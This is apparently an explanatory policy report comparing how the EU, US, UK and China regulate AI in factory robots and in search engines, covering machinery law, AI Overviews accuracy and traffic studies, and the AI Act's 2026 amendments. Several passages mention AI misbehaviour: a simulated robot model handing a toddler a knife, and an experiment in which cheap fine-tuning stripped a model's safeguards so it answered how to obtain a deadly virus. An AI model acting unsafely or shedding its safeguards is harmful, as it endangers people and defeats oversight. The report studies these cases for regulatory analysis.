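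European workers injured by a robot usually turn first to social insurance, and may also have a claim against the manufacturer. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product in its own right, so an injured worker may be able to claim directly from the AI model's supplier. Which firm's name is on the robot should then matter somewhat less, though the worker still has to show that the software was defective.

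### The rules for factories

The EU regulates both the machine and the workplace. Its 2023 Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must identify the hazards, reduce them and declare that the machine meets the legal requirements. For most machines the manufacturer can do this without an outside inspector, but an independent body must assess safety systems that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". Employers have separate duties, such as maintaining equipment and training staff, under EU workplace law and the national laws that implement it.

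Much of the practical detail comes from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Its first part is mainly for robot makers and its second for integrators. The revision brings in earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on how hard a moving robot may press against a person's body. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who changes a robot's speed limit could endanger workers. The standard is voluntary, but the EU can officially recognise such standards, and a manufacturer that follows a recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

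The United States has no federal approval system for factory robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, has no standard specifically for robots. Its inspectors apply general rules on machine guards and on cutting the power before maintenance. They can also rely on the employer's general duty to keep the workplace free from "recognized hazards" that could cause death or serious harm. An industry standard can serve as evidence that employers ought to recognise a hazard. These rules and the general duty apply to employers, so OSHA has little authority over a model developer with no staff at the plant.

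China, where most new robots go, combines safety rules with strong support for the industry. Its Work Safety Law makes employers responsible for safe equipment and training, and its national robot safety standards, published in 2011 and 2013, follow earlier editions of ISO 10218. In 2023 the industry ministry issued a plan for humanoid robots that set targets for mass production and reliable supply chains. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's 2026–2030 five-year plan aims to move AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth. A stricter Chinese safety standard could affect more new robots than any European or American rule.

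All three governments make the employer responsible for the workplace and draw on the same family of international standards. The number of software developers matters less under this approach because an inspector can start with a machine at a known address. OSHA, for example, can order a factory to repair a guard without first locating every contributor to a vision library.

### Can these rules handle software that changes?

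Many robot safety rules do not depend on predicting what the robot will do. In a traditional fenced cell, opening the gate stops the arm whatever program is running. The part of the controller that triggers this stop is separate from the part that chooses movements, so the stop will still work even if the factory retrains its picking model every week.

The separation matters because safety functions must be far more reliable than ordinary tasks. A common requirement for industrial robots, called performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million hours without such a failure, or about four months with a thousand robots running day and night. If an update changed how the model behaved, they might have to start again. A 96% success rate is acceptable for moving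 brackets if a failure means a dropped bracket, but it is far too low for a system that prevents the arm from hitting someone.

The difficulty grows when factories remove the fences. Humanoids are attractive partly because they can work in spaces designed for people. But a walking robot may fall over if someone cuts its power, so the traditional emergency stop can create a hazard, and engineers have been drafting a separate ISO standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. Google DeepMind has added a mechanism that adjusts a robot's movements as it works. According to 智东西's report, the mechanism raised the rate of safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. It is useful as an extra layer of protection, but if a factory relied on a learned mechanism like this instead of a fence, the software would become a safety function and would need much stronger evidence.

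The Machinery Regulation addresses part of this problem. The manufacturer of a machine whose behaviour evolves must include in its risk assessment any changes it can foresee when it sells the machine. The safety functions must keep the machine within its defined task and space. The manufacturer must also ensure that the machine records each version of safety software installed and keeps that record for five years after installation.

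However, it is unclear whether "self-evolving behaviour" covers the many models that learn before the sale and then stay fixed until the supplier sends an update. If it does not, these models would not need an independent assessment, even though the customer may receive a very different model every few months, which creates much the same risk as continuous learning. Regulators would do better to apply the rule to both kinds of model. Otherwise, suppliers could avoid outside assessment by delivering changes in batches.

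The regulation also gives a manufacturer's responsibilities to anyone who carries out a "substantial modification". A software change counts only if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. This test is easier to apply when an owner fits a stronger motor than when an owner retrains a picking model on photographs of new parts, because nobody may know whether the retrained arm will swing wider until they test it. A factory with no reason to suspect a new hazard may not check whether it has taken on the manufacturer's responsibilities.

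Checking the model before it reaches the robot is not enough either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written scenarios. In the simulations they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so ordinary use should not be expected to produce the same rates. The difference between the written and simulated results is still a good reason to test the complete robot, which machinery law already requires the manufacturer to assess.

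Some researchers doubt that even this would be enough. *AI robots can go rogue*, an article from the Oxford Martin School, argues that factory tests cannot show in advance how a model trained on internet data will behave in a kitchen, school or hospital room. The objection is weaker for robots that work in factories, where the owner controls the layout, trains the staff and can put the fence back, but it becomes stronger as companies give humanoids jobs among people.

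When factories in different countries use the same AI model, its supplier could send a faulty update to hundreds of them at once, and inspectors who each check a single factory would probably see only a local fault. In the EU, the manufacturer of a dangerous machine must alert the authorities, but the manufacturer is often an integrator that depends on the supplier to tell it what changed. National regulators can act on individual robots in their own country, but to trace a fault across borders they would need to share incident reports that identify the model and its version.

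## How does AI enter search engines, and who regulates them?

Far fewer companies supply search engines than factory robots. Google trains the models that write its AI answers, runs the search engine and decides what goes on the page, so it is both developer and deployer. One change to its software can reach billions of people. Regulators can easily identify the company, but they struggle to find out what its search engine shows different users. Several are also trying to change its behaviour at once, for different reasons.

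### From a web page to an answer

Google's guide for website owners divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. Serving a query such as "how to remove a tick without tweezers" means working out what the user wants, ranking pages and now, for some queries, writing an answer.

Long before the query, a program called Googlebot follows links around the web and downloads the pages it finds, including a health agency's page about ticks. This step, called crawling, relies mostly on ordinary software, though Google has used machine learning since 2018 to recognise spam. Google then indexes the page by analysing its text and images, working out which of several near-identical copies is the main one, and storing the result. The index works like the one at the back of a book, but covers hundreds of billions of pages.

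Older search engines mostly matched the words in a query to the words on a page. They gave little weight to common words such as "without", so a search that included "without tweezers" could put a page recommending tweezers first. In 2015 Google introduced RankBrain, which turns words into lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. It helped with queries that nobody had typed before, about 15% of each day's total. In 2019 Google added BERT, which interprets each word using the words on both sides, so it can tell "without tweezers" from "with tweezers". Google expected BERT to improve about one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

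Ranking orders the matching pages using signals such as their wording, the links to them, the user's location and what earlier users did. Resoneo's *Google leak*, a search consultancy's reconstruction from leaked documents, describes systems that analyse user behaviour to reorder results and train models, and evidence at Google's US monopoly trial supported this account. A search engine with more users therefore has more behaviour to learn from, which is why competition authorities care so much about search data.

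The newest step is writing an answer to the query. In May 2024, Google made AI Overviews, summaries at the top of the results page, a standard part of American search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) explains that a version of Google's Gemini model writes them from retrieved web pages and links to its sources. Google first decides whether to show one, using unpublished criteria. The tick query would probably get one, since Xu and colleagues saw AI Overviews on 84% of queries that began with "how".

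An AI answer based on web pages can still be wrong. Some old pages recommend burning a tick off or smothering it in petroleum jelly, which health agencies warn against. The model has to detect this conflict, and it can also omit a warning that the original page included. With a list of links, the reader could at least see which advice came from a health agency before reading it.

### Who supplies search and who uses it

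Google handles about 90% of the world's searches, according to figures cited in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). Microsoft's Bing had about 4% in 2025, but its influence is wider because smaller search engines such as DuckDuckGo buy most of their results from Microsoft. A few countries have strong local companies. Yandex handles most searches in Russia, Naver had about three-fifths of the South Korean market in 2025, and Baidu is the largest search engine in China, where Google closed its local service in 2010.

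All these companies now offer AI-written answers. Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, Yandex launched its Neuro service in 2024, and Naver introduced AI Briefing in 2025. Baidu said that by mid-2025 more than half of its mobile results pages contained AI-generated content. Google's AI Overviews have the largest known audience, which Google put at more than two billion people in July 2025.

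Chatbots are the main new competitors. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the European Union over the six months to March 2026, more than a third of the population. Many of them use it for things other than search. When OpenAI analysed messages from mid-2025, it classed about a quarter as requests for information. News is an even smaller use. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* states that 7% of online news readers get news from AI assistants, rising to 15% among under-25s.

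It is hard to say how often Google shows an AI Overview. One appeared on 18% of searches by a panel of Americans in March 2025, 42% of searches by a different group in early 2026, and 13.7% of the trending queries that Xu and colleagues tested that spring. These figures do not show a rise and then a fall, because the samples differ. AI Overviews appear mostly on longer queries and questions, whereas half of the trending queries were about sport and many were only two words long.

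### How accurate are the answers?

Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google from Virginia between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and got 7,583 AI Overviews. They used another language model to split the answers into 98,020 claims and check each against the pages Google cited. The pages did not support 11% of the claims. For about 4% of all claims, the pages contradicted the claim or each other, and for 7% the model found nothing in them about the claim. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

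The 7% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers left out cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which Google cites often. The cited sources were more credible than the ordinary first-page results, averaging 0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But good sources did little to make the claims more faithful, so Google cannot solve the problem just by choosing better websites.

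An unsupported claim may still be true. In a test for *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi measured correctness directly using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The Decoder reports that the test covered 4,326 searches, and that the share of correct answers rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But only 39% of the February answers were both correct and fully supported by their sources.

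Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims, while Xu and colleagues found it for 89%. Much of the gap may come from their methods. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues searched the whole page. Google objected that people rarely type such questions and that some of the official answers were wrong. Oumi also sells tools for building models like the one it used as a judge. The 91% is a reasonable estimate for hard trivia, but it is less informative about ordinary searches.

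Chatbots did worse on news in 2025. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources, and a major factual error in 20%. Gemini's answers had significant problems 76% of the time. The models tested are now out of date, and on the BBC's own material, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between two rounds of tests.

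### What happens to visits to publishers?

Publishers say AI Overviews take their readers, while Google says the links in them send people to useful pages. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides the best evidence, from an experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 36% of them to ordinary Google Search and 36% to a version in which the extension removed AI Overviews without leaving a gap on the page. The rest were assigned to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but so many dropped out that the results for this group are only suggestive.

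For queries that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose browser extension hid it, so AI Overviews cut clicks by 38%. Clicks on advertisements did not change. Users' satisfaction did not change either, which weakens the argument that better search makes up for publishers' losses. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%. The participants were fairly active desktop users from a paid survey site, so the effect may differ on phones.

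The effect on one large website looks much smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet launched AI Overviews. After the American launch, English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. (Xu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 15%, which the October 2026 version of the paper replaces.)

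About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole decline happened there, American search visits fell by about 12% to 14%. This is still well below the experiment's 38%, but the experiment counted only searches that triggered a summary, while the Wikipedia figure is an average over all searches. The comparison also doesn't rule out other causes, such as faster growth in chatbot use among English speakers.

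*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied 900 Americans in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. The researchers retrieved the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the original searches, so they may have misclassified some pages.

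Larger reported drops in search traffic often have several causes. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews existed for only the last of those three years.

### Which authorities act, and on what grounds?

| Authority and law | Concern | What it requires or seeks |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Digital Services Act (DSA) | Risks to the public from very large services | Risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits |
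| European Commission, Digital Markets Act (DMA) | The power of "gatekeeper" platforms | Equal treatment of rivals and access to search data |
| European Commission, competition law | Abuse of a dominant position | Possible changes to how Google uses publishers' work |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Google's "strategic market status" | Controls for publishers, fair ranking and data portability |
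| US federal courts, antitrust law | Illegal monopoly | An end to exclusive deals, and data for rivals |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Content and influence on public opinion | Registration, content controls and labels |

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search and Bing have been in this group since 2023, and the Commission added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, or face fines of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November as the deadline, but the law allows four months, which would be the end of December. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation's effects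 to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service.

The DMA aims to help competitors. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines from January 2027. Chatbots with search functions also qualify to receive the data, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). A week after the order, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results. The fine is only about 0.1% of its parent company's annual revenue, but continued non-compliance could cost up to 5% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) states that talks continue on how the decision applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode.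 This is difficult to settle because an AI answer is both a Google product and part of the results page.

The Commission has also been investigating Google's use of publishers' work in AI answers under ordinary competition law since December 2025. Over the summer it asked publishers whether Google's new way of opting out was useful to them. Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, French daily newspapers complained to the national competition authority (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026), and five other publishers' groups submitted evidence to the Commission (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026).

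Britain has gone further on opt-outs. Publishers previously could not keep their pages out of AI Overviews without also affecting their ordinary search listings. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, makes Google give publishers effective control over the use of their content in generative AI. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google needs nine months to offer this control for individual pages, which would take until March 2027. Two more requirements, on fair ranking and on letting users move their data, followed on 17 June.

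Agarwal and Sen object that an opt-out may do little for traffic. If one newspaper withdraws its articles, Google can write the answer from another's, and the reader still has less reason to click. In their data, links inside AI Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, objects that the CMA's proposals would do little to help rival search engines reach users or obtain data (KGI, 2026).

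In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default positions, partly because chatbots were bringing new competition.

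The government and Google have both appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling itself. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, they jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. Until the court rules, Google's competitors cannot be sure how much data they will get in the United States or for how long.

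China's search rules deal much more with content. In 2016 a student, Wei Zexi, died of cancer after spending his family's money on an experimental treatment he had found through a paid listing on Baidu. The authorities told Baidu to mark advertisements clearly and limit them to 30% of a results page. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, expressly cover search and require companies to register any algorithm that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023, public generative AI services have had to uphold "core socialist values" and take steps to make their answers more accurate. AI-generated content has needed labels since September 2025. Microsoft offers Bing in both China and Europe, so it must satisfy both sets of rules.

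### Conflicting aims

The data-sharing orders show how promoting competition can conflict with protecting privacy. A rare query can identify the person who typed it, for example by combining a surname with an illness. Small search engines also need rare queries most, because they see so few of them. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* explains that Google's own privacy method removed almost every rare search and left the data nearly useless for competitors. The Commission chose to release much more detail and protect it with anonymisation, contracts and audits. It drafted the method in line with joint guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, which should reduce the risk that one regulator forbids what another has ordered.

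Publishers' rights may similarly conflict with accuracy. If reliable newspapers and medical publishers withdraw their pages, Google will have to write its answers from the pages that remain. By giving publishers control, the CMA could therefore make it harder for Google to reduce misinformation, which the DSA also covers. Regulators could lessen the conflict by requiring Google to pay for content or link to it more prominently, but neither would fully resolve it. Payment would not replace the subscribers a publisher gains from visits, and large publishers would probably negotiate better terms than small ones.

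In July the Commission made chatbots eligible for Google's data because they are small competitors in search, and in August it put ChatGPT under its strictest content rules because so many people use it. The two decisions are compatible, since a service can have many users and still be a small competitor in search. But the more the first policy succeeds, the more companies the Commission will have to supervise under the second.

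All these authorities also need to know what answers people see. This is harder to check than a robot in its work cell, because an AI answer may change with the wording, place and day. Xu and colleagues had to make their program look like a human user, with irregular typing and a disguised browser, so that Google would not block it. The DSA provides a much better basis for an audit by giving approved researchers a right to data from the largest services, but only for research into risks within the EU.

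## Can one law cover both a factory robot and a search engine?

A single law for both would need a definition of AI that covers a robot's controller and a search engine's ranking system. It would also need duties that address both the risk of a robot crushing a worker's hand and the risk of a web page misleading millions of readers, and these duties have turned out to be harder to write than the definition.

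### Defining AI

Scherer thought that no available definition of AI suited a regulator. In his IEET commentary, John Danaher sets out the argument, which starts from a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They sort definitions into those about thinking like a human, acting like a human, thinking rationally and acting rationally.

Definitions of AI based on humans miss chess programs, which beat every human player without playing as humans do. "Thinking rationally" suggests that a machine has desires and intentions, and regulators are badly placed to decide whether it does. "Acting rationally" usually means pursuing a goal, which even a simple stamping machine could be said to do. This definition also leaves out systems that behave irrationally, which may be more dangerous.

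Danaher accepts all this but doubts it matters much. Governments already regulate energy, medicine and transport, and those categories are vague too. He would put a vague, over-inclusive definition in the statute and let regulators work out which systems deserve their attention.

That answer is good for lawmakers but less helpful to a company that has to know whether the law applies to it. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews with managers and software developers about putting AI principles into practice. One of the main obstacles was that companies had no procedure for deciding which systems the principles covered, so they often could not list their AI systems.

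Many governments now start from the definition of an AI system that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, revised in 2023. The OECD defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

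The EU's AI Act defines AI in almost the same words as the OECD, but its preamble adds that the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people. The OECD's definition has no such exclusion, and its explanatory notes state that programmers can build an AI model by hand.

| System | OECD definition | EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| Arm that repeats a programmed weld | Probably not AI, but open to argument | Not AI, because people wrote all its rules |
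| Arm controlled by a vision-language-action model | AI | AI |
| Search ranking that learns from users' behaviour | AI | AI |

The learned controller counts even if it stopped learning before the sale, since both definitions treat later adaptation as optional. A ranking formula that an engineer wrote by hand would fall outside the EU definition, like the programmed weld. But real products mix the two kinds of software. Google's ranking combines learned systems with ordinary code, and an old robot arm may have a new camera that uses a trained model. Such products fairly clearly contain AI, but it is unclear how much of the rest of the product should be treated as part of the AI system.

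The EU's first draft, in 2021, listed the techniques that would count as AI, including statistical approaches in general. Mökander and colleagues called this definition broad by any standard. The final wording is narrower but still covers both the learned robot and the search engine. Danaher's optimism about definitions therefore looks justified. But agreeing that both are AI does not settle whether they need the same rules.

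### Rules for the technology or for its uses

Horizontal regulation applies to AI as a technology, whatever people use it for. Sectoral regulation applies to one field of use, such as machinery or medicine.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for regulating the technology itself, starting at the research stage. Their main reason is that a model's abilities can go well beyond the task it was trained on and sometimes surprise its developers, as when a language model turned out to be able to play chess. People can also copy models quickly and cheaply, connect them to almost anything, and use them without understanding how they work inside. A regulator that looks only at finished uses therefore acts late and sees only those in its own field.

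Their opening example is an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which researchers spent about $200 on further training to remove the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model then answered a question it had previously refused, about how to obtain a deadly influenza virus. No sectoral regulator is obviously responsible for this problem, since the model was not part of a medical device, a car or any other regulated product. However, the experiment also shows a weakness in rules aimed at developers, because Meta had built in safeguards and someone else removed them.

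Shared faults are another reason for horizontal rules. If a robot, a medical device and a search engine all use the same faulty model, three regulators may each investigate what looks like an isolated failure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists problems that can occur in any field: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Lawmakers wanted the AI Act to deal with these problems and ordinary product law to cover the rest.

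Supporters of separate rules for each sector argue that some uses of AI can do more harm than others. In 2016 a panel of mostly AI researchers, convened for a long-running Stanford University study, concluded that regulating AI in general would be misguided because AI had no clear definition and its risks varied too much between fields. The British government took a similar view in a 2023 white paper, which left AI to existing regulators. It pointed out that a chatbot for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis.

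The other argument is that existing agencies already have the expertise. Labour inspectors know how a robot cell should stop when someone opens the gate, and competition lawyers know how a search engine can favour its owner's services. A new agency for all AI would need both kinds of specialist and would probably compete with the old agencies to hire them.

The Stanford panel's point about definitions is weaker now that dozens of governments have endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which include a definition of AI. Its point about different harms is as strong as it was in 2016, but it applies to finished products. Arbel and colleagues are mainly worried about the models inside those products, and they want rules for the technology itself in addition to rules for particular uses. A government can reasonably accept both arguments and regulate models with one set of rules for everyone and products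 by sector, though it would then be difficult to connect the two sets of rules.

### How the AI Act combines them

The AI Act is a horizontal law, meaning it applies across industries, but parts of it cover specific sectors. Its definition of AI is what Mökander and colleagues call a switch, because a system either counts as AI or does not. The duties it imposes form a ladder, becoming stricter as risk increases, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk.

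The EU AI Act's highest risk tier bans nine practices in every sector, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A factory robot that monitored workers' moods would generally be illegal even if it moved safely, although the Act makes an exception for medical and safety purposes.

High-risk systems are legal but have to meet detailed requirements. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy and security. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or assessing credit, or because it is part of a product that already has its own safety law.

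An AI system inside a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component (or the product itself) and the product needs an outside assessment under its own safety law. The 2026 amendments define a safety component as a component meant to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count unless its failure would be dangerous.

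How the law treats a robot therefore depends largely on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour" in machinery law, which is uncertain. If the phrase does not cover the robot's model, the robot may not need an outside assessment. If it does not need one, its AI is not high-risk either.

The Act imposes transparency duties on some lower-risk systems. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Most other systems have no special duties. Ordinary web search is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the Act sets no accuracy standard for Google's AI Overviews.

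A general-purpose model has no single level of risk, because people can adapt it to thousands of uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission's original proposal dealt only with levels of risk. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. Developers of these models must document each one, give useful information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the largest models, which the Act identifies mainly by a compute threshold, must also test for and reduce risks to society as a whole, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

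### The 2026 amendments

The rules take effect in stages. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for high-risk AI in products by a year.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
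| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking duties for older content generators |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

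Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. Without them, each firm must work out for itself what "adequate accuracy" means. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the European Parliament briefing lists the rest as still in development.

The amendments also contain an exemption that could matter as much as the delay. A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid significant improvements. AI products that change every few months will probably lose the exemption quickly, unless authorities treat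 few changes as significant.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says the EU has mostly given itself more time. That criticism is fair for job-application software, which will face broadly the same requirements 16 months later, but less so for machinery, where the amendments changed which law applies.

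The AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally going to apply directly to machinery, among other products. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a list of products that sectoral law governs almost entirely. They argued that machinery has its own characteristics and that manufacturers would otherwise face overlapping rules. The Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

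Trade unionists object that this leaves workers waiting. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. Afterwards, nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because the machine kept no record. Ståhl and Romani add that standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

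The delay is less of a special problem for machinery than their argument suggests, since the requirements for AI in other regulated products won't apply until August 2028 either. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, will also require some record-keeping. Their stronger point is that nobody yet knows what rules the Commission will write for machinery, whereas the requirements for other products are already law.

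### One model in two products

The European Parliament briefing names Google's Gemini as an example of a general-purpose model. A version of Gemini writes AI Overviews, and Google DeepMind built its first Gemini Robotics models on Gemini 2.0. Suppose an integrator in Germany buys a robot that runs a Gemini Robotics model and installs it in a car plant. The table shows the duties each party would have under EU law.

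| Step | In Google Search | In the factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training the general model | Google documents it, informs firms that build on it, and reduces risks to society | The same duties, also on Google |
| Adapting the model | Google marks AI-written answers so that software can detect them | No clear duty on Google, unless the adapted model is itself general-purpose or performs a safety function |
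| Building the product | Google assesses and reduces the risks of its search engine | The robot maker documents the arm; the integrator assesses and certifies the whole machine |
| Running it | Google pays for yearly outside audits | The factory owner maintains the robot and trains staff |
| Supervision | The European Commission, including its AI Office | National product-safety authorities and labour inspectors |

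Google is responsible for every step in Search, and the Commission supervises all of them. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sole authority to enforce the AI Act for AI built into very large search engines. The Office can demand access to a system, inspect offices and impose fines. Officials will look first at the risk assessments and audits that platform law already requires.

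Even so, the amendments' preamble says that officials who obtain information from a company under either platform law or the AI Act can use it to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Officials who learned about a fault in AI Overviews during a platform investigation might therefore have to ask Google for the same facts again.

The factory robot involves more companies and more authorities than the search engine, and Google's position is less clear. The AI Office oversees systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, but not AI in regulated products, so national authorities remain responsible for robots. The duties for general-purpose models may also not apply to the robotics model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model qualifies as general-purpose mainly if it can generate language, images or video, and it is unclear whether the guidelines cover a version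 that generates movements.

Now suppose that a new Gemini model is more likely to overlook the word "not". In Search, it might recommend a treatment that its source warned against. In the factory, a worker might tell the robot not to use the left-hand tray, and the robot might use it anyway. (Further training for robotics might remove the fault, so it would not necessarily appear in both places.) Several risks in this example have no clear owner:

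- Nobody has to check whether a fault in Search also affects robots. Google must report serious incidents that involve its largest models, but it may never learn that an accident in a factory began with one of them.
- The supplier may have no duty to test how an update changes the robot's ordinary movements if separate equipment performs the safety functions. The integrator has the duty to assess the machine it sells, but may not be there when the update arrives.
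- Faults can come from the combination of model, camera and factory layout. The integrator is responsible for the combination on paper, but cannot inspect the model.
- A single user who follows a wrong search answer has little protection in advance. Platform law deals with risks to society, and the AI Act does not treat ordinary search as high-risk.

The integrator's lack of information looks like the easiest of these gaps to close, because the AI Act already has a rule for it. When a company builds another firm's model into a high-risk medical device, for example, the two must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The amendments also tightened the duties of a firm whose system someone else turns into a high-risk one. That firm must normally explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly ruled out that kind of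 use.

Neither rule is among those that the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to carry over into machinery law, which cover risk management, record-keeping, quality management, monitoring and incident reports. The Commission may not have the power to add duties for model suppliers, because lawmakers asked it to add health and safety requirements for the machines. A German integrator would still receive the general documentation that Google owes anyone who builds on Gemini. It would have to negotiate with Google for anything more specific about the robotics model, and few integrators are in a strong position to do that.

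### How experts would divide responsibility

The AI Act's division of duties is a political compromise, and specialists might have divided the duties differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about this question. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

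The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, they scored seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Responsibility meant a mixture of having a duty to act, having the skills and resources to act, and contributing to the harm. Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus only if more than 60% of experts chose the median score and at least 90% were within one point of it.

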